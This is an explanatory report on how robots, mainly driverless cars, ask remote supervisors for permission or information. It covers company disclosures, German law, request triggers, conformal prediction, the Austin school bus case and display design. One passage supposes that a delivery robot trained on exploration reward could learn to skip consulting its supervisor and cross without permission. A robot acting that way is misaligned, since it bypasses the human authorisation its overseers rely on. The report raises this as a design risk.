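# Explaining a robot's exception request to the supervisor who must authorise it

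## What an exception request is and who answers it

An exception request is a robot's request for permission or information before it does something outside its normal rules or abilities. For example, a driverless car may need to cross a solid line to get round an obstacle, or a delivery robot may meet an object that its software cannot classify. The supervisor is the person who answers the request, usually from a remote operations centre. Companies also call supervisors remote assistance agents, operators or tacticians. After the supervisor answers, the robot's on-board system (the software and sensors that perceive, plan and act) carries out the move or keeps the robot where it is.

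Most of the public evidence comes from driverless cars, shuttles and trucks. AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* describes a typical case from a 2023 best practice by the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry programme under the engineering body SAE. Construction equipment blocks a lane, and temporary lane lines lead around it over the shoulder. The vehicle detects the lines and could follow them, but its rules normally forbid driving on the shoulder. It sends its sensor data to a supervisor, who looks at the scene and confirms that the shoulder is acceptable here. The vehicle then drives around the site by itself.

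### One request from start to finish

The fullest public descriptions of the procedure are letters that seven companies sent to US Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026, which his office published on 31 March (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), from the driverless-truck company Aurora, is the first in the collection. The companies' procedures differ in detail but follow much the same order.

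The robot must first be able to wait. According to Motional's letter, its robotaxi comes to a safe stop and then asks for help when it meets unusual traffic controls at a pickup point. Waymo's vehicles do not always stop, and the on-board system keeps making driving decisions while a request is open. In the AVSC scheme, developers define in advance the thresholds or situations that trigger a request. DGITM's *Automated road transport safety demonstration* (2024) reproduces this scheme for the French transport ministry.

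The vehicle sends data with its request. Motional's vehicle, for example, sends the context of the situation and its own plan. Software then finds a supervisor. Waymo's system matches each request with someone from a common pool whom the company has trained and certified for that type of question. Tesla wrote that its supervisors cannot connect to a vehicle at will and must wait for internal software to assign them one.

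The supervisor now has to work out what is happening. Waymo's *Fleet response* describes giving them live feeds from the exterior cameras, a three-dimensional graphic of what the car perceives around it, and a control for rewinding the available feeds. If traffic cones stand in an odd arrangement, the vehicle may ask which lane they close, and the supervisor simply picks one. In harder cases, the supervisor asks the vehicle to use a particular lane or draws a path for it to consider. Waymo said the average time from request to answer, including transmission and the person's thinking, was a matter of seconds.

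Before acting on an answer, the on-board system checks it against the robot's current surroundings. Motional wrote that its vehicle will not proceed if it detects an object in the planned path. Waymo cited a recorded case in which a vehicle waited before taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it, then moved once the road had cleared. Sometimes the vehicle stays stopped even after receiving an answer, and roadside staff come to retrieve it. If nobody answers, an Aurora truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo told the senator that its on-board system resolves the vast majority of its requests before a supervisor replies.

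German law requires a version of this sequence. The country's road traffic act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 1909), now includes rules for driverless vehicles. If a vehicle could continue only by breaking traffic law, it must put itself into a minimal risk condition, stopped in the safest available place with its hazard lights on. It must then propose possible manoeuvres and supply data for judging the situation. The supervisor, called the technical supervisor in the Library of Congress's English summary (2021), must assess the proposal and release it if the data allow a judgement and the manoeuvre does not endanger traffic safety, so inadequate data are a reason to withhold release. The vehicle must also check any manoeuvre that the supervisor specifies, and stop instead if it would endanger people.

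The vehicle checks for danger to people. It made the request because every way forward would break a traffic rule, so the supervisor must decide whether to set the rule aside. An on-board system that works exactly as the act requires could still carry out an unlawful and unjustified manoeuvre if it detected nobody at risk.

### Assistance, driving and monitoring

Exception requests belong to remote assistance, in which the robot keeps control of its own movement. The usual reference is SAE J3016, the standard that defines the vocabulary of driving automation. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) quotes its wording. In remote assistance, which is "event-driven", a remote person gives "information or advice" to a vehicle in driverless operation so that the trip can continue when the on-board system meets a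 situation "it cannot manage". In remote driving, a remote person performs part or all of the driving task in real time, including braking, steering and accelerating, or performs the fallback when that task fails.

A person who steers a vehicle past an obstruction from a desk is driving it remotely, while a person who sends an instruction that the vehicle carries out by itself is assisting it. SAE's magazine Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) uses these two examples of overtaking to explain the standard.

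AVSC defines monitoring, a separate activity, as continual oversight of a vehicle's operation from beyond line of sight. A person who monitors has to notice trouble unprompted, whereas a supervisor in an event-driven scheme may know nothing about a vehicle until its request arrives. The British vocabulary is stricter than the American one. BSI (2023), the UK standards body, counts monitoring as remote driving if the person watches in order to make immediate, safety-critical interventions. Waymo insists in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its supervisors do not continuously monitor vehicles. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, wrote to the senator that its team does monitor the fleet, although its tacticians give guidance only when the vehicle requests it.

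The phrase "information or advice" understates what an answer can do. AVSC's own examples, in the DGITM document, include confirming or changing a planned manoeuvre or path, telling the vehicle what an unknown object is, and temporarily changing a driving policy or the zones in which the vehicle may drive. French law lists acknowledging a manoeuvre that the system proposes as an act of remote intervention. The system remains responsible for carrying out the manoeuvre, but it has asked for and received permission. If a vehicle will not move without the supervisor's approval, the supervisor is authorising the move, whatever the company calls the job.

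Philip Koopman, who works on autonomous-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told AutoVision News that under the AVSC document the vehicle keeps full responsibility for safe operation and the remote assistant has no safety-critical function. This is in tension with the standard's own definition, which applies to situations that the on-board system cannot manage. Brettin and colleagues use the example of a construction site to show why this matters. The vehicle reaches the site, calls a person, drives through with that person's help and resumes normal operation on the far side. It can wait at the entrance, but halfway through it is outside the conditions it was designed for, and if the connection fails there, it may also be unable to stop safely. In earlier simulations, some of the same researchers found that braking in a straight line on an urban road, with another vehicle close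 behind, could count as unsafe under their assumptions. A company's assurance that its vehicle is safe without the supervisor is therefore easier to accept when the vehicle asks for permission than in the minutes after permission is given.

### What seven companies told the senator

The companies gave the descriptions below in reply to a senator who had openly questioned their practices, and they had a commercial interest in making the human role look small.

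| Company | Name for the supervisor | What the supervisor gives | Remote control of movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Remote assistance specialist | Information or advice | None |
| May Mobility | Remote assistance agent | Suggestions, or approval of a choice the vehicle proposes | None |
| Motional | Remote vehicle assistance agent | Approval of the vehicle's plan, or another path | None |
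| Nuro | Remote assistant | Limited, structured input | None |
| Tesla | Remote assistance operator | Advice, path changes, discrete commands | Last resort, at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Remote assistance agent | Answers to specific requests, suggested paths | A 2 mph tool for clearing a lane, so far used only in training |
| Zoox | TeleGuidance tactician | Assessment of the scene, suggested paths | None |

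The process May Mobility describes is the closest to a request for permission. Its supervisors suggest or approve driving choices that may take the vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior", and the on-board system can still reject, adjust or delay them. Motional's vehicle also makes a proposal, which the supervisor may replace with another, such as two successive lane changes to get around a blocked pickup area.

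At Waymo the exchange looks more like a query. The vehicle requests a specific piece of information, sometimes when it could proceed with confidence anyway, and then uses or rejects the answer. It may not have to wait for that answer. The distinction between permission and information is less sharp than it looks, though, because a supervisor who tells a car that the cones close the left lane has in effect sent it into the right one.

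Tesla gives its supervisors more control than the others do. They can nudge a vehicle forwards or backwards over a short distance, and can take direct control once they have exhausted every other option. They can take over only at 2 mph or less, and the system then caps the speed at 10 mph, though elsewhere in the same letter Tesla wrote that direct input starts only from a stationary position. Direct control is remote driving under the J3016 definition. Waymo's tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road is a borderline case, in which a specially trained supervisor would prompt the car to creep forward at fixed steering angles.

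What counts as an exception also changes with the software. Motional reported that in 2022 about 90% of its remote interactions concerned unusual static obstacles, and that better lane changing and avoidance had cut this share to about 6%. These percentages don't show whether the total number of interactions rose or fell. None of the seven companies would disclose how often its supervisors step in.

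These accounts have had few outside checks. Waymo told Senator Edward J. Markey that the certification company TÜV SÜD audited its programme in 2025 and examined, among other things, whether the work met the definition of remote assistance, but this is also Waymo's own account. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from Markey's office, questions the companies' common claim that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. It cites a Waymo car in Austin that illegally passed a school bus after a supervisor gave it incorrect information. This case shows that a wrong answer can get past the on-board check, though it cannot establish how often that happens.

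### Robots off the road

Pavement delivery robots work in a similar way, though far less detail about them is public. Ali Kashani, chief executive of Serve Robotics, told TechCrunch that in parts of Los Angeles his company's robots drive with the remote video feed off and can request assistance if they come across something unexpected. The supervisor would then authorise a way past it. The robots also turn their video on while crossing intersections so that a person can see the crossing. This is monitoring unless the robot also waits for approval before it crosses. Starship Technologies, another delivery company, aims to have its robots handle more than 99% of their work autonomously and keeps remote assistance as the fallback, according to R&D World.

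Jones (2026) reports in *Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets, literally* that Coco Robotics' earlier robots relied on remote human drivers, and that only the model it launched in February 2026 operates without them. A person largely chose the path for the earlier robots, so they had less to request.

The definition would equally fit two hypothetical cases. A warehouse picking arm might ask which of two overlapping parcels to lift, and the supervisor would authorise a grasp. A drone might ask to leave its approved route to avoid a crane, and the supervisor would authorise a detour. Findings from road vehicles may only partly apply to such machines, since an arm can usually wait without risk to anyone, while a drone in the air cannot wait for long.

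### Seeing through the robot

The central difficulty with exception requests is that the supervisor judges a scene mostly through the robot that is unsure of it, so whatever confuses the sensors may also be missing from the supervisor's screen. A crash in which one of Coco's robots hit a bus shelter illustrates this. In GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say*, Carl Hansen, a vice president at the company, explained that muted light had made the shelter's glass hard for the sensors to detect, and that a remote operator had decided to steer around one of the posts, through the shelter. By his account the operator chose the path, so the case may be closer to remote driving than to an exception request, but the difficulty is the same in both.

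Seeing the robot's raw pictures instead of its interpretation helps a supervisor only sometimes. When a Serve robot crashed into a bus shelter, the glass was hard to see in the video from the robot's point of view as well. A supervisor can add knowledge of the world, for example that bus shelters tend to have glass sides, and that knowledge has to make up for a view that is usually worse than a bystander's.

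The supervisor needs what researchers call situation awareness, which is knowing what is present, what it means and what will happen next. At a roadworks site, this could mean seeing the cones, understanding that they close the left lane, and expecting the lorry behind them to pull out. A supervisor may see the cones without anticipating the lorry's move, particularly if they joined the scene only seconds ago.

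The robot may also give a reason for its request, and this stated reason can mislead. Suppose a car reports "lane blocked by roadworks" while cones stand in full view. The explanation is plausible, meaning it sounds right to a person, but it is faithful only if the cones caused the request. If the car actually stopped because its software could not classify a sheet of plastic blowing across the road, the supervisor would study the cones, find a way round them and never consider the plastic.

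A supervisor can make a false approval, by authorising a request that should have been refused, or a false refusal, by refusing one that should have been authorised. A wrong answer to a factual question counts as a false approval, as when a supervisor tells a car that a school bus is not loading children although it is. A supervisor makes a false refusal by keeping a car waiting behind a parked van although the other lane is free and the manoeuvre lawful. Refusing can also be dangerous, because it leaves the robot standing wherever it stopped. Brettin and colleagues note that a minimal risk condition may still carry more risk than is acceptable. A car halted in a live traffic lane is probably an example.

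## Deciding when the robot asks and what question it puts

A robot's designers have to choose which events trigger a request and what question the robot asks. If it asks too rarely, it will sometimes act when it should have waited, but too many requests wear out the people who answer them. The wording of the question also matters. "Is that bus showing its signals?" and "May I pass that bus?" can lead to the same manoeuvre, but the supervisor learns what the vehicle will do next only from the second.

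### What sets off a request

A conflict with a rule is the easiest trigger to define. The on-board system compares each path the robot could take with the rules in its software, and if every path that makes progress breaks a rule, the robot stops and asks. This works only when the robot detects that a rule applies. A car that misclassifies a temporary no-entry sign as an advertisement finds no conflict and drives on.

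Low confidence covers some of those cases. The software scores its confidence in each conclusion or plan, and the robot asks when the best score is too low or when two plans score almost equally. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) describes several earlier systems of this kind, including one from 2024 that used the uncertainty of the robot's own control policy to decide when it needed help. Another, from 2022, requested help in states that the robot might be unable to reverse out of, so it took account of the consequences of a mistake, which a confidence score does not measure.

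An unfamiliar scene needs its own trigger because the software's confidence can be high when it should be low. Software that can only classify objects as cars, vans or buses has to divide its confidence among those three, and may label a carnival float a bus with near certainty. Designers can add a separate test of how far the new sensor data lie from the training data. The German road traffic act requires a driverless vehicle to recognise its own limits and stop when it reaches one, but does not specify how the vehicle should recognise them.

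The last common trigger is lack of progress. Jiang and colleagues used two such rules as a baseline. The robot raised an alert if it moved less than 0.04 metres in more than 12 seconds, or if the area it had explored did not grow over 10 seconds. Rules like these are simple and don't require knowing what went wrong. However, they trigger late, and they can't detect a robot that is moving smoothly but doing the wrong thing, such as a car that wrongly drives past a school bus.

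### When an answer is worth the interruption

All four triggers detect trouble in the robot, but none takes into account whether a person could help. Decision theory's standard way of including that is the value of information. The robot compares the expected loss from its best action now with the expected loss from its best action after hearing the answer, and asks the person when the difference is larger than the loss from asking.

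Suppose a car has stopped behind a lorry. The car estimates an 80% chance that the lorry is parked and a 20% chance that it is queuing for a traffic light. The costs below are invented and in arbitrary units.

| Action | Lorry is parked | Lorry is queuing |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0 | 50 |
| Wait | 10 | 0 |

If the car decides alone, passing has an expected loss of 0.2 × 50 = 10 and waiting has an expected loss of 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the car waits. A supervisor who is always right would reduce the expected loss to zero, so the answer is worth 8. If interrupting the supervisor adds a loss of 2, the car should ask.

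Supervisors make mistakes, which lowers the value of their answers. A supervisor who is right 90% of the time will report a queuing lorry as parked in 2% of all cases, with a loss of 50 each time, and a parked lorry as queuing in 8%, with a loss of 10. The expected loss is 1.8, so the answer is still worth 6.2. If the supervisor is right only 60% of the time, the expected loss rises to 7.2 and the answer is worth 0.8. That is less than the loss from interrupting the supervisor, so the car does better to wait without asking.

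The calculation is unreliable when its inputs are. A robot rarely has a trustworthy estimate of how bad a collision would be or how accurate the person on duty is, and its 80% estimate may be wrong in the scenes where it most needs help.

### A policy that learned when to ask

Jiang and colleagues at the Australian research agency CSIRO and Monash University had a robot learn these quantities from experience instead. Their robot explores partly unknown places such as tunnels, and a remote operator can help by setting a waypoint, a spot on the map for it to head towards. At each moment, the robot decides whether to carry on or request help based on a short history of its speed, movement, explored area and time since the last alert, and a local map of obstacles.

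A neural network estimates the long-run reward of each action, and the robot takes the one with the higher estimate. During training, the network also had to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make if a person stepped in. Making these predictions trains the network to represent both the robot's ability and the person's usefulness, though the predictions don't directly determine which action the robot takes.

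The researchers trained the policy offline, on recordings of 134 simulated missions. Each step scored +1 if it added explored ground and −1 if it did not. An alert followed by a useful intervention earned about 6 to 11 points, depending on the ground gained, and one followed by a useless intervention lost a point. If nobody responded, the alert lost a point when the robot freed itself and gained a point when the robot stayed stuck.

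In simulation, the learned policy beat the no-progress rules with both kinds of simulated operator. With operators modelled on novices, the robot explored 217 square metres on average, against 190 under the fixed rules, and recovered in 41 seconds instead of 101. The researchers also replayed 40 situations with and without an intervention. The robot gained 7.7 square metres more with the intervention, which suggests that the help made a difference and the robot was not about to recover anyway.

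Twenty people then supervised a real four-legged robot outdoors while also checking its object detections. Each person did three ten-minute sessions in random order: one without alerts, one with the fixed rules and one with the learned policy.

| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Number of alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
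| Alerts that led to a useful intervention | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

Under the learned policy, the robot covered about 14% more ground and sent 37% fewer alerts than under the fixed rules. The participants, most of whom were novices, did not rate the learned alerts as more useful or trust the robot more, and the difference in recovery time was not statistically significant. The field trial also left out the two stronger baselines from the simulation, so it shows that the policy beat crude fixed rules outdoors, but not how much of the gain a simpler learned method would have achieved.

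Applying this result to permission requests requires care, because a robot in this experiment carries on exploring when it does not ask. The reward counts ground covered and has no term for harm or for breaking a rule. A delivery robot trained the same way could learn that its supervisor seldom helps, stop consulting them and cross the road without permission. When an action needs authorisation, a robot that does not ask must stay in the safe fallback state. Learning could still help the robot decide when to ask again or which supervisor to ask.

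### Conformal prediction

Nobody knows what a confidence threshold of 0.7 means until they have compared it with results. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses past cases to set the threshold so that the error rate stays below a chosen level. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren and colleagues, 2023) applied it to robot requests. The robots in the study used a language model to list possible next steps and give each a confidence. If such a robot is told to put "the bowl" in a microwave when a metal bowl and a plastic bowl are both on the counter, it should find two steps plausible and ask which bowl the person means.

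For a driverless car, the method starts with calibration cases, which are past scenes where someone has established the right option. In this example, there are 99 cases and the acceptable error rate is 10%. For each case, the designer subtracts the software's confidence in the right option from 1 to get a score. A high score means the software assigned low confidence to the right option.

The designer sorts the 99 scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Suppose this score is 0.75. In every new scene, the car then keeps each option with a score of at most 0.75, which means a confidence of at least 0.25.

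The car meets an obstruction and rates passing at 0.55, waiting at 0.35 and reversing at 0.10. Only passing and waiting reach the 0.25 threshold, so two options remain and the car asks. If it had rated passing at 0.80 and waiting at 0.15, only passing would have remained and the car would have passed without asking. With a longer list of options, all of them might fall below 0.25, and the car should ask then too.

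The guarantee comes from ranking the new scene's score among the scores of the 99 old ones. If the new scene is of the same kind as the old ones, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places. It therefore has a 90% chance of landing in the first 90, and whenever it does, the right option is on the car's list.

A stricter error rate leads to more questions. At 5% the designer would take the 95th score. If that score were 0.92, the car would keep every option with a confidence of at least 0.08, and reversing would join the list. The number of cases also limits how strict the designer can be. With 99 cases the lowest usable error rate is 1%, and a rate of one in a thousand requires at least 999. For rare and serious errors, such as misjudging a school bus, collecting that many examples could be the hard part.

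The guarantee is also limited in two other ways. First, it is an average over all scenes. If 2% of scenes involve school buses, the method could leave the right option off the list in every one of them and still reach 90% overall by including it in 92% of the rest. Second, it covers only whether the list contains the right option, not whether the final decision is right. If the car asks in 40% of scenes and supervisors pick the wrong option in 5% of those, their mistakes can add as much as two percentage points to the error rate.

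The larger weakness is that new scenes may differ from the calibration cases. The counting argument assumes that old and new scenes come from the same source in no particular order. Suppose the designer collected the 99 cases in dry summer daylight and the car now drives through sleet. The software may give the right option a confidence of 0.05 where it used to give 0.6, and the share of scenes in which the right option clears the threshold could drop from 90% to 70% or lower. The method does not detect this drop. If the software gives passing a confidence of 0.90 when the right option is to wait, the list contains only passing and the car does not ask.

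Fresh calibration cases from the new conditions restore the guarantee, but somebody has to notice that conditions have changed, so a separate trigger for unfamiliar scenes is still worth having. Successive requests raise a related difficulty because each answer changes the scene in which the next request arises. Ren and colleagues dealt with this by calibrating on whole sequences of steps.

### Three forms of request

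Once the robot has decided to ask, it can pose a factual question, propose a manoeuvre for approval, or offer a choice of options. The section "Saying why the robot asked" covers how it should word its reasons.

| Form | Example | What the supervisor sees of the consequences | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual question | "Which lane do the cones close?" | Nothing directly | What the robot will do with the answer |
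| Approval of a manoeuvre | "May I cross the solid line to pass this van?" | The proposed manoeuvre | The alternatives that the robot discarded |
| Choice among options | "Pass, or wait?" | Several manoeuvres side by side | Anything missing from the robot's list |

Factual questions are quick to answer and draw on what people are good at, such as recognising an odd arrangement of cones. The supervisor doesn't need to know how wide the vehicle is or how fast it can pull away. However, the software alone determines which action follows from the answer. A supervisor who would never approve driving past a loading school bus might still misread a small picture of one and press "No".

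A request for approval shows the supervisor the action the robot proposes, so they can object to it even if they cannot say which fact the robot has got wrong. But it presents only one plan, and the easiest response is to accept it. A supervisor who sees a workable route across a solid line may never learn that the robot could have waited twenty seconds for the van to leave.

Asking the supervisor to choose among options shows them the alternatives, and conformal prediction produces a suitable list as a by-product. The supervisor can then compare the results of passing and waiting, provided the screen shows a path or an outcome for each and not just a label. The list can still omit the right answer. Ren and colleagues included an entry for "an option not listed here", which lets the person report this.

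A vehicle could also combine the forms by asking about the cones, working out a path from the answer and then showing that path for approval. This takes a second exchange and several more seconds, so it makes most sense where a wrong answer could hurt someone. None of the studies discussed here compares the three forms with the same supervisors and scenes, so this comparison rests on reasoning about what each form displays.

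### Releasing a manoeuvre under German law

German law requires approval for the kind of request already described, where a driverless vehicle could continue only by breaking traffic law. The current text from the Bundesministerium der Justiz, which includes amendments up to May 2026, shows how sections 1d to 1f relate to each other.

Section 1d defines the technical supervisor as a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle and release manoeuvres, so software cannot fill the role. Section 1e requires the vehicle to propose manoeuvres and supply data "so that" this person can decide whether to release them. The amount of data therefore depends on what the decision requires rather than on what is convenient to transmit. The vehicle must also signal the need for a release visibly, audibly or in some other perceptible way.

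Section 1e has an alternative set of requirements for other impairments that prevent the vehicle from coping by itself. It is enough that the supervisor can specify a manoeuvre and that the vehicle can carry it out on its own and call on the supervisor with enough time in reserve. The vehicle need not propose anything. This makes sense because a system that fails to interpret the scene may be unable to suggest a sensible manoeuvre, but it gives the supervisor more work.

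Section 1f sets out the supervisor's duty on both routes, which is to assess the manoeuvre and release the vehicle to perform it. A legislative document of the Deutscher Bundestag, the German parliament, contains the same pairing. Read literally, the section leaves little discretion, because release is compulsory once the conditions on data and traffic safety are met. A supervisor with good data who sees no danger has to release the vehicle, even if waiting another minute would have avoided breaking the rule.

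The sections do not list which data are sufficient. Section 1g, on record-keeping, requires the vehicle's keeper to store the number and times of releases and the commands and information sent to the vehicle from outside. It does not mention the pictures or other data that the vehicle sent to the supervisor. An investigator could therefore learn from these records when a bad release happened and what the supervisor sent, but might not be able to reconstruct from them what the supervisor had seen.

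The German trigger also depends on the vehicle recognising that a rule prevents it from continuing. A vehicle that cannot tell whether the rule applies must establish that first. A Waymo car in Texas was in this position in January 2026.

### The school bus in Austin

The main public account of this case is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a page by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB published it on 3 March 2026 as preliminary information that may change.

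At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street in Austin stopped in the right lane to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus showing these signals. The street has two through lanes in each direction, an extra turning lane and no central divider. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry.

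An empty Waymo car approached the school bus from the opposite direction in the left through lane and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then overtook the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus in the lane to the Waymo car's right. A supervisor in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a car behind it did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

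This was a false approval in the form of a factual answer. The car had rightly stopped and could lawfully have stayed there. At least on the NTSB's account, the supervisor answered a question about a bus and did not approve a manoeuvre. The software treated the answer as permission to go.

The question also combined whether the vehicle was a school bus with whether its signals were active. A bare "No" could mean that the supervisor saw an ordinary bus, or a school bus with its signals off. The two mistakes have different remedies, and the reply does not show which one occurred.

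The NTSB gives the order of events but does not say that the passing cars prompted the car's question. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reported that they did. If the traffic did contribute, the car was treating the behaviour of drivers who were breaking the law as evidence about the signals.

The most important gap is what the supervisor saw. The NTSB does not describe the screen, the camera views, the picture quality or whether the lights and stop arms were visible. It also does not give the time between prompt and reply, or say whether the supervisor could answer "I can't tell" or knew that "No" would send the car forward. The page refers to video evidence and notes that the bus had external cameras, but even clear footage from the bus would not show what the supervisor in Michigan could see.

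The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked whether the supervisor held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information, but neither is known. Waymo told the senator that the one-way delay for its supervisors in the United States averages 150 milliseconds. That would be too short to explain the error, since the bus was stationary with its signals on throughout the exchange, but an average does not rule out a fault on that connection.

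It is also unclear how typical the case was. A month earlier, in December 2025, Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software because of similar incidents. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the US road safety regulator began examining in November 2026 whether that update had worked, since most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed the update everywhere. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The defect behind the recall was that cars slowed or stopped for a bus and then drove on. The public accounts do not establish how many of those cars had consulted a supervisor first, so the wrong answer on 12 January may be rare or part of a pattern. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, pointed out that the reports come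 mainly from Austin because its school buses carry enforcement cameras. Similar errors elsewhere could easily go unrecorded.

The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reported that the agency has since added a 25 March school bus pass to the investigation. According to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, the investigation was expected to take 12 to 14 months, while Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24. Either estimate would put the final report in 2027 or later.

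### Whether a vehicle can reject a wrong answer

Zoox claimed more firmly than Waymo that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Waymo wrote only that its system "can also reject" suggestions "if it deems it appropriate", and the car in Austin did not reject the answer.

The claim may be sound for one kind of advice and weak for another. None of the companies has published how its check works, so what follows is inference. When a supervisor suggests a path, the vehicle can compare it with what its sensors detect at that moment, so the check and the advice rest on separate evidence. Waymo's example of the car that waited for a cyclist fits this pattern.

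When the vehicle asks for a fact, its own evidence has not settled the matter, so it lacks the knowledge it would need to reject the answer. Checking the path for obstacles doesn't solve this problem. The lane past the Austin bus may well have been empty, but driving along it was still illegal. The danger to children at a stopped bus comes largely from the chance that one will step out from behind it. The German act's check of a supervisor's manoeuvre for danger to people would help here only if the software accounted for children it could not yet see.

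A vehicle could do better by combining the supervisor's answer with its own evidence instead of relying on the answer alone. Suppose the vehicle estimates a 60% chance that the bus's signals are active, and supervisors answer this question correctly 95% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active falls to about 7%. If the vehicle had started at 90%, the same "No" would leave it at 32%, which is far too high to drive past the bus. The vehicle could then stay where it is and ask a second supervisor.

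These figures assume that the supervisor and the software make mistakes independently, but they often won't, because both depend on the same cameras. If low sun washes out the flashing lights, a second supervisor would see the same washed-out picture as the first.

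## Showing the supervisor what the robot sensed

A supervisor can catch a robot's mistake only if the display contains some sign of it. Most remote displays combine camera pictures with the perception output, which is the on-board system's estimate of what objects, lanes and signs are present. Cruise, Motional and Zoox have all shown interfaces with several video streams next to an abstract drawing of the road and the detected objects (Wolf and Diermeyer, 2025, *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*). None of these companies has published its complete interface, so design advice has to come from a few laboratory studies and from working out what each decision requires.

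### What the display has to carry

Suppose a car has stopped behind a parked van and asks to cross a solid line to pass it.

| On the display | What the supervisor can judge from it | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw camera views | What is physically there | A cyclist that the software missed stays invisible |
| Perception output | Which objects the robot will react to | The supervisor assumes that the robot has detected the cyclist |
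| Rewind | What happened before the request | A van that pulled in ten seconds ago looks abandoned |
| Time stamps | How old each picture is | A frozen picture passes for a live one |
| Position and planned path | Where the robot would go | The supervisor has a different manoeuvre in mind from the one the robot makes |
| Sensor faults | Which views to distrust | A failed sensor makes the road look empty |
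| Areas the robot cannot see | Where something could be hidden | The space behind the van looks clear |
| Confidence | Which conclusions need checking | A guess looks the same as a firm result |

The display should draw the planned path at the vehicle's full width and mark where the vehicle returns to its lane. A thin line through a gap looks feasible even when the vehicle is too wide to fit.

Blind areas are easy to overlook because software that draws only detected objects leaves the space behind the van, where a child could be standing, as blank as an empty road. Shading that space shows the supervisor that the robot has no information about it. The display should likewise grey out the part of the picture that a failed sensor covers, because the supervisor is already looking there and could easily miss a warning in a list of system messages.

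The scene keeps changing while the supervisor watches a replay, so the display should keep a live view open and clearly mark the replay. Otherwise, the supervisor may approve a move based on a gap in traffic that has since closed.

Wolf and Diermeyer collected 57 kinds of display element from more than 60 existing interfaces for remote operation and for drivers. Their list includes oil temperature and window heating, but no way to rewind and no marking of blind areas.

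### Why raw and interpreted views belong together

The raw view can show an object that the software missed or mislabelled. If the camera shows a cyclist beside the van but the perception output has no box around the cyclist, the supervisor knows that the car may plan its path as if the cyclist were not there. The supervisor should then refuse the request, however reasonable the manoeuvre looks.

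The opposite error also occurs. In a simulator study by Schrank, Walocha and colleagues (2023), *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance*, a vehicle stopped at a puddle that reflected the surrounding buildings. The software detected an obstacle and could not determine whether the vehicle could continue. A person can recognise the water at once from the camera picture, but may not be able to tell how deep it is.

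Showing the supervisor both the raw video and the robot's interpreted view reveals where the two differ, so the supervisor can check those places before approving anything. Supervisors who see only the video could easily assume that the robot has detected whatever is obvious to them. The interpreted view alone reproduces the robot's errors in a tidy drawing, which can look more definite than the sensor data behind it.

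Designers can draw the robot's perception output over the video or show it in a separate panel. Drawing it over the video saves the supervisor from matching objects between two pictures, but a thick outline can cover important detail, such as a child's legs below a parked car. Outlines may also draw attention away from anything that lacks one. A button that hides the outlines uncovers the detail and makes it easier to notice what was not outlined. An overlay can also highlight the image regions that most influenced the software. The section "Checking that the explanation is accurate" examines how reliable this method is.

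The outlines and the video must come from the same moment. If the outlines are 0.3 seconds newer than the picture under them, the outline of a car travelling at 13.4 metres per second (about 30 mph) appears four metres ahead of the car. The supervisor could mistake this for a perception error, or get used to misplaced outlines and ignore a real error.

Video is also not fully raw, because compression can blur out small or distant objects. Adding data from a different type of sensor, such as lidar, helps. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and works in the dark, so its data may show a person in black clothing at night who does not appear in the video.

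### What experts and users wanted to see

Wolf and Diermeyer asked nine people with at least a year's experience in remote operation to rate the 57 elements. They randomly assigned four to consider remote assistance and five to consider remote driving. Each expert rated every element 0 (irrelevant), 1 (nice to have) or 2 (necessary) at each of five stages, from normal driving through the intervention and back. The researchers then built a mock-up for remote assistance from 29 of the elements, most of which averaged at least 1.

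Thirty-six people with an average age of 26 tried the mock-up online. They saw a series of photographs covering about 50 metres of an American residential street and clicked on the road to guide the vehicle forward. Afterwards they sorted the 29 elements into the same three categories.

| Element, during remote assistance | Experts (4) | Online participants (36) |
|---|---|---|
| Camera video | 2.00 | 1.75 |
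| Vehicle speed | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| Planned path | 1.75 | 1.56 |
| Map | 1.75 | 1.14 |
| Highlighted obstacles | 1.50 | 1.53 |
| Transmission delay | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| Network quality | 1.50 | 0.92 |
| Confidence score | 0.75 | not in the mock-up |
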